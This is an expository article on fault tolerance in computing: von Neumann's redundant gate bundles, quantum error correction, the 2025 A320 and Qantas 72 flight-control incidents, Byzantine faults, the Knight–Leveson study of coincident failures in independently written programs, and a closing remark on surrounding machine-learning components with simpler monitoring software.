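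The restoring gates make errors as well, so some wires will always be wrong. This does no harm if the fraction stays below 7 per cent. In a large bundle, random errors largely average out, and the chance of exceeding the limit falls very quickly as N grows. Von Neumann did the full calculation for circuits made of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1 and are sufficient to build any logic circuit. For ε = 0.5 per cent, he got:

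| Wires in each bundle | Probability of malfunction per operation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^-2 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10^-6 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^-10 |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10^-19 |

When an editor recalculated the probabilities in 2010, the values for these sizes were up to about three times higher, which makes little difference when they fall this fast.

### The threshold and the cost

Von Neumann's NAND construction works only if the gates have an error rate below 1.07 per cent. Larger bundles can then make the probability of a malfunction as small as the designer likes. At higher error rates, that probability stays above a certain level however large the bundles are.

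The 1.07 per cent limit applies to this design, not to unreliable gates in general. In 1991, Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved that the exact threshold for three-input gates is 1/6. In 1998, William Evans and Nicholas Pippenger found that the threshold for two-input NAND gates is about 8.9 per cent. Both results are for circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate.

Below the threshold, the amount of redundancy needed depends mainly on the number of operations. If a computation has m operations and may go wrong with probability at most η, it is enough for each operation to malfunction with probability at most η/m. In von Neumann's approximation, adding about 1,200 wires to each bundle makes a malfunction ten times less likely. A computation with a million times as many operations therefore needs about 7,000 more wires per bundle. The bundle size grows with the logarithm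 of m, which requires far less hardware than tripling the circuit at every step.

The constant factor was still enormous. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds, and wanted it to run for eight hours between errors. This would require about 14,000 wires per bundle. His construction replaces each gate with three gates per wire in the bundle, or about 42,000, so the computer would have needed about 105 million tubes. He called the method impractical for the technology of his day. He also considered whether the brain used a similar method, but thought it probably worked on different principles.

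Gács (1986) explains why reliable computation with unreliable components always requires massive parallelism. Information decays wherever the computer stores it, even temporarily, so the computer must keep repairing all of it during the calculation. A single repair unit could not keep up in a large computer, because while it repaired one part, the information in the other parts would decay.

Transistors were so reliable that ordinary computers never needed bundles of thousands of wires. Designers mostly protect memory with error-correcting codes and use voting for a few critical systems.

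### Quantum error correction

Quantum computers have made the threshold a practical problem, because their components are about as unreliable as the gates in von Neumann's calculation. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reported that large quantum processors had only recently reached 99.9 per cent accuracy, or one error in 1,000, for operations that link two qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. Many applications need error rates below one in 10 billion.

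An unknown quantum state cannot be copied, so a quantum computer cannot make three copies and vote. Measuring a qubit also disturbs the state it holds. But the computer can use extra qubits to check the parity of a group of data qubits without revealing the stored state. A conventional computer then works out which errors probably occurred. Together, the physical qubits store one logical qubit, which should be more reliable than any of them.

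How many errors a code can repair depends on its distance, the smallest number of single errors that can turn one codeword into another. Hamming's seven-bit code has distance 3, so a word with one error is still closer to the original than to any other codeword. When d is odd, a code of distance d can repair (d − 1)/2 errors, and it takes at least (d + 1)/2 to defeat it. If p is the physical error rate and p_th is the threshold, the logical error rate is therefore roughly proportional to

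(p/p_th)^((d+1)/2).

Increasing the distance by two multiplies the logical error rate by p/p_th. The rate therefore halves at each step if p is half the threshold, and doubles if p is twice the threshold, because the extra qubits then introduce more errors than the code can remove.

The threshold depends on the code. According to Quanta Magazine, it was about 0.01 per cent for the earliest quantum codes, and nobody knew how to build qubits that reliable. The surface code arranges qubits in a square grid in which only neighbours interact. *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) put its threshold at about 0.75 per cent.

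Google tested surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 on the same 105-qubit chip. Each increase of two in the distance reduced the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14, and at distance 7 the rate was 0.143 per cent per cycle of checks. The largest code used 101 physical qubits to store one logical qubit, which lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. A Chinese team measured a factor of 1.40 on its own processor and published the result in December 2025, according to Quantum Computing Report.

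The lowest error rate so far comes from Quantinuum, a company that uses electrically charged atoms as qubits. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, tested a different code on the company's 98-qubit Helios processor. Each run lasted 20 cycles:

| Distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Runs that failed | Errors per million cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
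| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

The error rate fell by a factor of about 12 at each step. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only three failures, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 15 errors per million cycles. Even the upper end is far below the 772 per million that Google reported for distance 7 in *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025).

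A larger reduction in error at each step greatly reduces the number of qubits needed. If Google's 2024 trend continued, an error rate of 10^-10 per cycle would require a distance of 51 and about 5,200 physical qubits per logical qubit. On Helios's trend, it would require a distance of 17 and about 430 physical qubits. Both estimates extrapolate a long way from three measured points.

These results are for storage, and computation is harder here too. Lavasani and colleagues measured about 70 errors per million operations on two logical qubits at distance 5, compared with 38 per million cycles for storage. Helios had too few qubits to test such operations at distance 7. The tests also used only a limited set of operations, which a conventional computer can simulate efficiently. In simulations of superconducting chips like Google's, *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum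 processor* (2026) found a clear benefit from larger codes only when physical error rates were half their present values.

### What these methods assume

Redundancy works best when errors are independent, an assumption that von Neumann called unrealistic. Even a small departure from independence matters. Suppose three copies vote and each is wrong with probability 0.001, and 1 per cent of these errors come from a cause that affects all three. That cause alone makes the vote wrong ten times in a million, compared with three times in a million for independent errors. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and adding more copies does not prevent it.

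Google found such a limit in its own hardware. To look for rare errors, the team ran a simpler code at distances up to 29. This code protects against only one type of error at a time. Beyond distance 15, the error rate stopped falling as fast as the formula predicts, and it levelled off at about 10^-10 per cycle. About once an hour, a burst of errors hit some 30 neighbouring qubits. The team did not know the cause. A forecast based only on the smaller codes would have missed this limit. Butler and Finelli gave a similar warning about extrapolating to failure rates that nobody can measure.

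The error rate must also stay below the threshold throughout the computation. Quantum processors drift out of adjustment, and until recently operators had to stop the computation to recalibrate them. In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction*, Google used the results of the parity checks to adjust more than a thousand control settings automatically. When Google deliberately introduced drift, this method and similar adjustments to the decoder made the logical error rate 3.5 times more stable.

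Finally, there must be a correct result to restore. Hamming's decoder moves a damaged word to the nearest codeword, and von Neumann's restoring stage moves a bundle towards the value that most of its wires carry. Neither checks whether the original value was right. If three faulty Pentiums do the division that Tim Coe found, all three return the same wrong quotient, the voter outputs it, and error-correcting memory then preserves it. For that division, the probability p that each processor is wrong is 1, so the probability that the voter is wrong, 3p² − 2p³, is also 1.

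Identical copies can therefore compensate for faulty components but not for a faulty design, so engineers have also tried having separate teams write different versions of a program. Redundancy can still support a proof such as seL4's, because error-correcting memory makes the proof's assumptions about the hardware much more likely to hold.

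## The 2025 Airbus A320 pitch-down and redundancy in flight computers

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in clear weather and smooth air when it pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines to remove the latest software from a flight-control computer on thousands of aircraft, because radiation might corrupt the computer's data. Airliners have several layers of protection against this kind of corruption, and the new software had apparently weakened at least one of them.

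### What investigators have established

AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* lists seven flight-control computers on an A320, including two elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs. The elevators are the surfaces on the tail that push the nose up or down. According to Airbus's crew manual, ELAC 2 normally controls them, and ELAC 1 takes over if it fails. (AirlineGeeks describes ELAC 1 as the master and ELAC 2 as the backup.)

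JetBlue's engineers used flight-recorder data to identify a pitch fault in ELAC 2 as the cause of the pitch-down, and the airline replaced the unit, according to a JetBlue report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. The uncontrolled movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* by the French accident investigation agency BEA. BEA thinks the movement probably happened during a switch from one ELAC to the other.

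The NTSB, the American accident investigator, is leading the inquiry. Its preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), mentions the design of the ELAC software only as "a possible contributing factor" that Airbus had identified. In August 2026, the unofficial archive NTSB Reports still listed the investigation as ongoing. In July, the European regulator EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) again described an ELAC malfunction as a possible factor and did not mention radiation.

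The radiation explanation comes from Airbus (2025), which announced that its analysis of the event had revealed that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Its *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) to airlines described a vulnerability to solar flares in the ELAC B model of the computer when it ran software version L104. Airbus has not published the underlying analysis.

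A single event upset is a bit flip caused by one energetic particle, without lasting damage to the device. The Sun is an unlikely source in this case. SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors solar activity, notes that there was no burst of solar protons in late October, and that most experts therefore suspect a cosmic ray from further away. This is consistent with Airbus's claim that the software is vulnerable, since particles from either source can flip a bit. But nobody has published direct evidence that a bit flipped in ELAC 2 on that flight.

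Some later accounts sound more certain than the evidence allows. A regional working paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, gives the root cause as a vulnerability to solar flares and cosmic radiation, which can produce a single event upset. It also calls the ELAC malfunction a contributing factor, dropping the word "possible".

Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus dispute the radiation explanation. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that their complaint points out that the French investigators named a switchover between ELACs, not radiation. The complaint also alleges that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during such switchovers across the fleet. The investigators' omission of radiation is weak evidence, because AeroInside dates the same description of the event to 7 November, three weeks before Airbus announced its analysis. The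 two explanations are also compatible, since a flipped bit in ELAC 2 could have caused the switchover. The alleged history of similar faults would be stronger evidence if the plaintiffs can document it.

### The recall

Airbus and the regulators acted on 28 November, before anyone had established the cause. Their orders affected around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. Airlines had to return to an earlier software version, L103+, by reloading it or, as The Air Current reported, by replacing the computer with one that already contained it. Airbus expected the work to take three hours.

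In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 needed the change. The FAA estimated labour at $255 per aircraft, excluding parts. The worst case it considered was an elevator movement that exceeded the strength of the aircraft's structure, the sort of failure the 10^-9 target is supposed to exclude. That risk justified a few hours of maintenance even if the radiation explanation later turns out to be wrong. EASA's directive of July 2026 still prohibits L104 but allows later versions that do not have the problem.

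### How a flight computer contains a flipped bit

Cosmic rays hit atoms in the upper atmosphere and release neutrons, which are a few hundred times as common at cruising altitude as at sea level. If a neutron strikes an atom in a chip, the collision can release enough electric charge to change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. Dewi Daniels, an engineer who helped write the main international standard for aviation software, explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026) that airliners do not use radiation-hardened chips because they are bigger, heavier and slower and need more power. He suspects that such changes to stored data are quite common in flight and that most aircraft systems cope with them.

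A large fleet makes this plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that each ELAC has one flipped bit every 10,000 hours. If 6,000 aircraft, each with two ELACs, fly ten hours a day, the fleet has 12 flipped bits a day. Almost all of them must be harmless, or pitch-downs would happen regularly.

Error-correcting memory, which uses codes like Hamming's, repairs a flipped bit in a stored word, but it does not protect data while the processor is using it. Suppose the processor reads an elevator angle of 2 degrees (00010 in binary) into a register, and a particle then flips the leftmost bit, changing the angle to 18 degrees (10010). When the processor writes this back, the memory calculates check bits for 18, so the error correction then preserves the wrong angle. Daniels notes that the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, has the same weakness.

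Aircraft designers therefore rely mainly on redundant computers. In triple modular redundancy, three computers, or channels, do the same calculation, so if a particle causes an error in one, the other two outvote it. Airbus instead builds each flight-control computer as a pair of channels. The command channel calculates where the elevator should go, and the monitor channel repeats the calculation independently and compares the results. A disagreement does not show which channel is wrong, so the whole computer disconnects and another takes over. Two such computers have four channels, one more than a voting system needs, but they do not depend on a voter.

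The comparison cannot be exact, because the two channels read their sensors at slightly different moments and get slightly different results even when both are working. Designers have to choose how large a disagreement must be, and how long it must last, before the computer disconnects. If they set the limits too low, healthy computers will switch themselves off in turbulence, but if they let a disagreement last half a second, a wrong command can move the elevator for that long.

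Software can add another layer of protection. In the early 2000s, Daniels worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380. The system already had redundant computers, but EASA also required protection in the software. The team identified the critical data and kept three copies of each value, one of them with every bit inverted. If a particle changed one copy, the program could restore it from the others. If an electrical disturbance set all three to the same pattern, the program could detect the error because the inverted copy would no longer be the inverse of the other two. The program recorded how often it found a corrupted copy, but Daniels does not know the counts.

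Industry guidance also recommends many smaller precautions, such as recalculating values, checking that a memory address is in the permitted range before using it, and regularly rewriting the settings of the processor and other devices. If a flipped bit traps a program in an endless loop, a watchdog timer can detect that the program has stopped responding and restart it.

### How new software can weaken the protection

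L103+ and L104 both run on ELAC B hardware, so particles flip bits equally often whichever is installed, but a new version can still change how the software responds to a flipped bit. Among other precautions, the guidance recommends avoiding checks for exact equality. Suppose a program counts the steps of a task and stops when the counter reaches 100. At step 50, a particle flips the bit worth 64, and the counter jumps to 114. The program stops early if it checks whether the counter is at least 100, but continues past the end of the task if it checks whether the counter equals 100. On working hardware the two checks behave identically, so a programmer could replace one with the other and every ordinary test would still pass.

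An update that makes a program more efficient can have a similar effect. Suppose the old version recalculates a limit on elevator movement from sensor readings 50 times a second. If a flipped bit corrupts the limit, the next calculation replaces it within a fiftieth of a second, before the elevator has moved far. The new version calculates the limit once at the start of the cruise and stores it, so a corrupted limit may remain in use for hours.

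Nobody outside the companies and agencies involved knows whether L104 contained either kind of change. Daniels guesses that L104 introduced a new function whose results the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software kept too few spare copies of critical data. A contributor to a system safety mailing list suggested, in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, that a condition in the new code might depend on a stored value that a particle could corrupt. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither writer had seen the code.

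To find such a weakness, testers must flip bits deliberately and observe the result. They cannot try every possibility here either. A computer with a million bits of memory that repeats its calculations 100 times a second has 3.6 × 10^11 combinations of bit and cycle in a single hour of flight, and the effect of each may depend on what the aircraft is doing. A proof about the software may not help either, because such proofs usually assume, as seL4's does, that the hardware works.

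If Airbus is right, the pitch-down required both a physical fault, the flipped bit in one computer on one aircraft, and a design fault, the missing protection in every copy of L104. Replacing JetBlue's ELAC 2 with another unit running L104 would have left the aircraft just as vulnerable. A single incident led to a recall of thousands of aircraft because they shared the design fault.

### Qantas flight 72

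The cause of an earlier Airbus accident is better documented. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72 pitched down twice while cruising at 37,000 feet. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its final report in 2011.

The A330 has three units that measure its speed, altitude and angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift, so the flight-control computers push the nose down before that happens. On flight 72, one unit began sending brief bursts of wrong data, including angles of attack of about 50 degrees. The ATSB concluded that the unit was attaching the wrong labels to its data, for example by sending the aircraft's altitude with the label for angle of attack.

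The flight-control computers had a filter for such spikes. They normally used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2, but first compared each angle with the median of all three. If one differed too much, the computers ignored the new readings and kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than a second, they stopped using that unit for the rest of the flight.

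This worked for a single spike and for a unit that stayed wrong. It failed if a second spike was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended, because the computers then accepted the new reading:

| Time | Reading from unit 1 | What the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | Correct | Current readings |
| First spike | About 50° | The last good value |
| During the next 1.2 seconds | Correct again | The last good value |
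| Second spike, as the 1.2 seconds end | About 50° | The wrong reading |

The computers therefore responded to a stall that was not happening and moved the elevators to push the nose down. The other two units were working correctly throughout, and the median of the three angles would have stayed close to the true value, but the computers combined the angles by a rule that let the wrong data through. Comparing the flight-control computers with one another could not reveal the mistake, because they all used the same rule.

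According to the ATSB, this was the only time the flaw caused a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. Ordinary flight testing would almost certainly have missed it, but an engineer who thought of two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could have tested that case in minutes. Airbus changed the rule afterwards.

The ATSB did not find what triggered the fault in the measuring unit. It considered a particle strike, among other triggers, but had too little evidence to estimate how likely that was. The JetBlue investigation may end with the same uncertainty, because a single event upset leaves no damage.

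### Byzantine faults

On flight 72, the bad unit sent the same wrong data to all the flight-control computers. A fault is harder to handle if it makes a unit send different data to different computers. Such faults are called Byzantine, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease compared the units of a computer system to generals who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors.

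An ordinary hardware fault can cause a component to send conflicting values to different receivers. In a digital signal, a high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0. A damaged transmitter may produce a voltage in between, which one receiver reads as 1 and another as 0. Triple modular redundancy relies on all three channels starting from the same input. If they read the signal differently, each can calculate correctly and they may still produce different results.

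An obvious remedy is for the receivers to compare what they received. Three computers are too few for this to work. Suppose computer A sends a bit to B and C, and at most one of the three is faulty. If A works, every other working computer must accept the bit that A sent. If A is faulty, B and C may accept either bit, but they must accept the same one. B and C tell each other what they received from A, and B finds a contradiction:

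| What is wrong | B receives from A | C reports to B |
|---|---|---|
| C is faulty; A sent 1 to both | 1 | 0 |
| A is faulty; it sent 1 to B and 0 to C | 1 | 0 |

B has the same information whether A or C is faulty, so it must make the same decision in both cases. If C is faulty, B has to accept 1, because A works and sent 1. B must therefore also accept 1 when A is faulty. In that case, C receives 0 from A and a report of 1 from B. C would receive the same messages if A were working and B were faulty, and it would then have to accept 0, so it must accept 0 here too. B and C therefore fail to agree when A is faulty. Sending more messages does not help, because a faulty computer could keep sending reports consistent with either case.

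A fourth computer solves the problem. Suppose A sends a bit to B, C and D, and each passes on what it received to the other two. Each then takes the majority of its three values. If A is faulty and sends 1 to B and C but 0 to D, all three have two 1s and one 0, so they accept 1. If D is faulty and A sent 1, B and C each have 1s from A and from each other, so they accept 1 whatever D sends.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that, in general, reaching agreement despite m faulty computers requires at least 3m + 1 computers in total, or seven for two faults. The rule assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message, for example by setting a deadline. It also assumes that a faulty computer can misreport what it received. If every message carries a signature that no other computer can forge, three computers can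 tolerate one fault. B and C can then show each other the signed messages from A, see that A signed both a 1 and a 0, and fall back on a value chosen in advance.

Kevin Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, has described a fault of this kind that affected a Space Shuttle on 13 May 2008, while technicians were loading fuel for mission STS-124. Four identical computers were running the same software. One disagreed with the other three, and a few seconds later a second one disagreed as well. During troubleshooting, the last two also stopped agreeing with each other. All four computers were working correctly, but a cracked diode in a unit that sent them data made them receive different values from the same source. Four computers are enough to tolerate one such fault, but only if they exchange the values they have received before using them.

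## The Knight–Leveson experiment: do separately written programs fail independently?

The four Space Shuttle computers all ran the same program, so a mistake in it would have affected all four. N-version programming tries to mask such design faults by voting, as voting among identical copies masks physical faults. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority output. Calculations of the benefit usually assumed that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program. Two or more versions failed on the same input about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

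Advocates of the method had relied on this assumption. Some argued that voting would make up for less reliable versions, so each would need less testing, and one suggested buying programs from hobbyists by mail order. Others proposed running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and accepting any answer on which they agreed. This would avoid the work of building a test oracle, but it would miss mistakes that both versions shared. Airbus already used two different programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways did the same for signals around Gothenburg.

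### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight taught at the University of Virginia and Leveson at the University of California, Irvine. Students at Virginia wrote nine of the versions and students at Irvine wrote 18. They programmed a simplified anti-missile system, a task that came from an aerospace company. The program reads up to 100 points representing radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor by checking 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. An earlier experiment had used the same task, so Knight and Leveson could remove ambiguities from the specification. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other.

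Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging. The finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program because a common set would have tended to remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs, using 15 computers intermittently from May to September 1984. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. If each input represents an unusual radar event, and such events happen every ten minutes, a million inputs correspond to about 20 years of use.

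Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007, or seven in 10,000. With the failure rates of these particular versions, independence predicts that two or more will fail together on about 126 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255:

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
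| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, which understates the result, because the number of coincident failures was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. Versions written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on only 936 inputs, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

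### Mistakes that several programmers made

The versions contained 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. In one case, the specification required programs to compare angles with limited precision, and four programmers compared their cosines instead. This works in exact arithmetic, but the cosine barely changes for angles near zero. For example, the cosines of 0.1 and 0.2 degrees are both 1.0000 to four decimal places, so a program that keeps only four places treats the two angles as equal.

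Another shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. If the three points are in line, the angle is 0 degrees when the chosen point is at one end and 180 degrees when it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One version failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first version failed every time the other did.

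Faults that occurred in only one version tended to be simpler. One programmer typed y[i] instead of y[j], which caused 1,297 failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch most random slips but miss the misconceptions that several people share. People who hold a misconception are also likely to build it into their test data.

Knight and Leveson found that many coincident failures came from seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. The versions failed together because these faults affected the same inputs.

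### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. In 1990 Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the objections and answers them one by one.

Avizienis argued that a more disciplined method would have removed most of the faults. In his own experiment, six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages, and the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not measure how often versions fail together, and that Avizienis had published no failure rates. Later testing of his programs found five more faults, including another identical pair, so shared faults made up a much larger proportion of the faults that the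 earlier tests had missed.

The critics also said that students had written poor programs in a casual process, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson compared their results with those of other experiments:

| Experiment | Versions | Inputs | Average failure rate, one version | Average failure rate, three versions voting | Failures independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
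| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | No |
| NASA and four universities | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | No |
| Kelly, at UCLA | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | Not tested |

The comparison with John Kelly's programs may be unfair, because he may have deliberately chosen difficult inputs. The NASA experiment is a better answer to the critics, because it used a development method close to the one Avizienis recommended and Kelly, himself one of the critics, helped to run it. It also led researchers to reject independence.

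Another objection was that the task was too small to allow much variety, with a specification of six pages against 64 in Avizienis's experiment. Knight and Leveson replied that both programs were tiny by industrial standards. They had deliberately kept their specification short by leaving out advice on how to solve the problem. Avizienis's specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the versions more alike.

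Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected to the definition of failure. He argued that if two versions fail in different ways, the voter does not output a wrong answer, because no two outputs agree. Knight and Leveson replied that a program that gives no answer has still failed. Who is right depends on the application. In the Gothenburg system, a disagreement between the two programs turns the signals red, which is safe because trains can stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

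The results still show a benefit from voting. Three versions voting together failed about a seventeenth as often as a single version did on average. Their failure rate was about 40 in a million, but it would have been about one in a million if the versions had failed independently. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, call the benefit considerable and mention aircraft and railway systems that have been very reliable in long use. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, agree that several versions are usually better than one, but say there is no agreement on how much better. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on the method for ultra-high reliability, though they never claimed it was useless. They also noted that almost nobody had compared it with spending the same money on testing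 or proof.

### Why separate work does not make failures independent

The programmers did not need to copy from one another, or even to share a background, for their programs to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose version would fail on x. If we pick two programmers at random, the probability that both their versions fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use, gives

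P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Independence predicts only the first term, (average of θ)². Unless every input that occurs in use is equally hard, the variance is positive and versions picked in this way fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each makes a tenth of all programs fail, while the rest cause no failures. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. If one version fails, the input must be hard, so the other version's chance of failing on it is 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

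Voting among three versions still helps in this example. On a hard input, two or more fail with probability 3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent, so the system fails on 28 inputs in 100,000, compared with 100 for a single version. But voting makes errors more likely on inputs that each version gets wrong with probability greater than one half, so adding versions cannot eliminate failures on inputs that most programmers get wrong.

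### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers come from the same population. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to teams that use different methods. An input may then be hard for one method and easy for another. If the two methods have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, the formula becomes

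P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. In the numerical example, suppose each method has its own 1 per cent of hard inputs. If both methods have the same hard inputs, the two versions fail together once in 10,000, as before. If the two sets overlap only by chance, the versions fail together once in a million, the same rate as for independent failures. If the sets do not overlap, the versions never fail together, which is better than independence.

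In the straight-line problem, for example, two teams could use methods that have trouble with different inputs. One team could measure the angle, and the other could calculate the area of the triangle that the three points form. The area is zero whichever point is in the middle, so the second team cannot make the mistake of forgetting the 180-degree case. But if the points are very close together, the area is tiny even when they do not lie on a line, and a program with limited precision might round it to zero.

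Choosing such methods requires some idea of what will be difficult, and a mistaken specification affects both teams whatever methods they use. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats a negative covariance as unlikely in practice, but adds that Eckhardt and Lee's result is then the worst case. Knight and Leveson reached a similar practical conclusion. Hardware designers work out which causes could make several parts fail together and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the designs different.

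### What an experiment cannot show

The versions tested in experiments did not fail independently. Better versions might, but engineers would have no way of finding out. Suppose three versions each fail on one run in a million and run once a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the failures are independent, the probability that two or more fail together during an hour is about 10^-8. Without that assumption, the probability could be anything from zero to about 1 per cent.

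Testing for coincident failures directly takes almost as long as a life test of a single ultra-reliable program. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version has a 10^-5 probability of failing in an hour, so if the versions were independent, a given pair would fail together with a probability of 10^-10. If the true rate of coincident failures were 10^-7 an hour, a test lasting 100 years, or 876,000 hours, would still have a 92 per cent chance of showing none. Engineers who concluded from such a test that the versions were independent would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

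An experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently yields data only if the versions fail together often enough to be observed. It can therefore refute or support independence for fairly unreliable programs, as Knight and Leveson's experiment refuted it, but extending either result to ultra-reliable programs is extrapolation. Butler and Finelli consider a more elaborate model that would calculate the rate of coincident failures from quantities that are easier to measure, but showing that the model holds at very low failure rates would take even more testing.

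### A simple channel beside a complex one

The calculation for Sizewell B multiplied the chance that a complex primary system fails by the chance that its simple backup is not perfect. Littlewood and John Rushby explained why this is valid. Call the primary channel A and the backup channel B, and let pfd_A be the probability that A fails on a demand and pnp_B the probability that B is not perfect. Even if an imperfect B fails whenever A does, the probability that the system fails on a demand is at most

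pfd_A × pnp_B.

Whether B contains a fault was settled when engineers built it and does not change from one demand to the next. If pfd_A is known, learning that B contains a fault therefore does not change the chance that A fails on the next demand, so pfd_A can be multiplied by the probability that B contains a fault. Two failure probabilities cannot be multiplied in this way, because both may be higher on the same hard input.

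The assessor is still uncertain about the two numbers. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure that pfd_A is one in 10,000 and pnp_B is 1 per cent. The other 10 per cent is the chance that everyone has misunderstood the plant, in which case the figures are 1 per cent and 50 per cent. The average of pfd_A is then about 0.0011 and the average of pnp_B is 0.059, and their product is about 64 in a million. But the correct average of the product is about 500 in a million, because both numbers are high in the same circumstances.

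Burns and Littlewood apply the method to the narrower problem of whether a control program finishes each calculation by its deadline. Channel A uses the processor's advanced features, and engineers measure how long its tasks take. Channel B runs only the critical tasks, with simpler scheduling, and engineers calculate an upper limit on its running time from the program and a model of the hardware. They argue that doubts about the measurement and the calculation have different sources, so the assessor may be able to treat those doubts as independent. If A misses one deadline in 1,000 hours and there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis of B is wrong, the system misses a deadline at most once in 100,000 hours on average. The deadlines must also be right, because an aircraft can crash even when both channels meet every deadline if the deadlines are too long for stable flight.

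### Guarding AI components

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend a similar arrangement for systems that contain machine learning. They argue that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence, and that nobody understands the internals of a trained model well enough to provide the remaining confidence. They therefore trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that monitor its behaviour and intervene when necessary. These components may contain some AI if others check them, but the last ones should be conventional software that engineers can analyse thoroughly.

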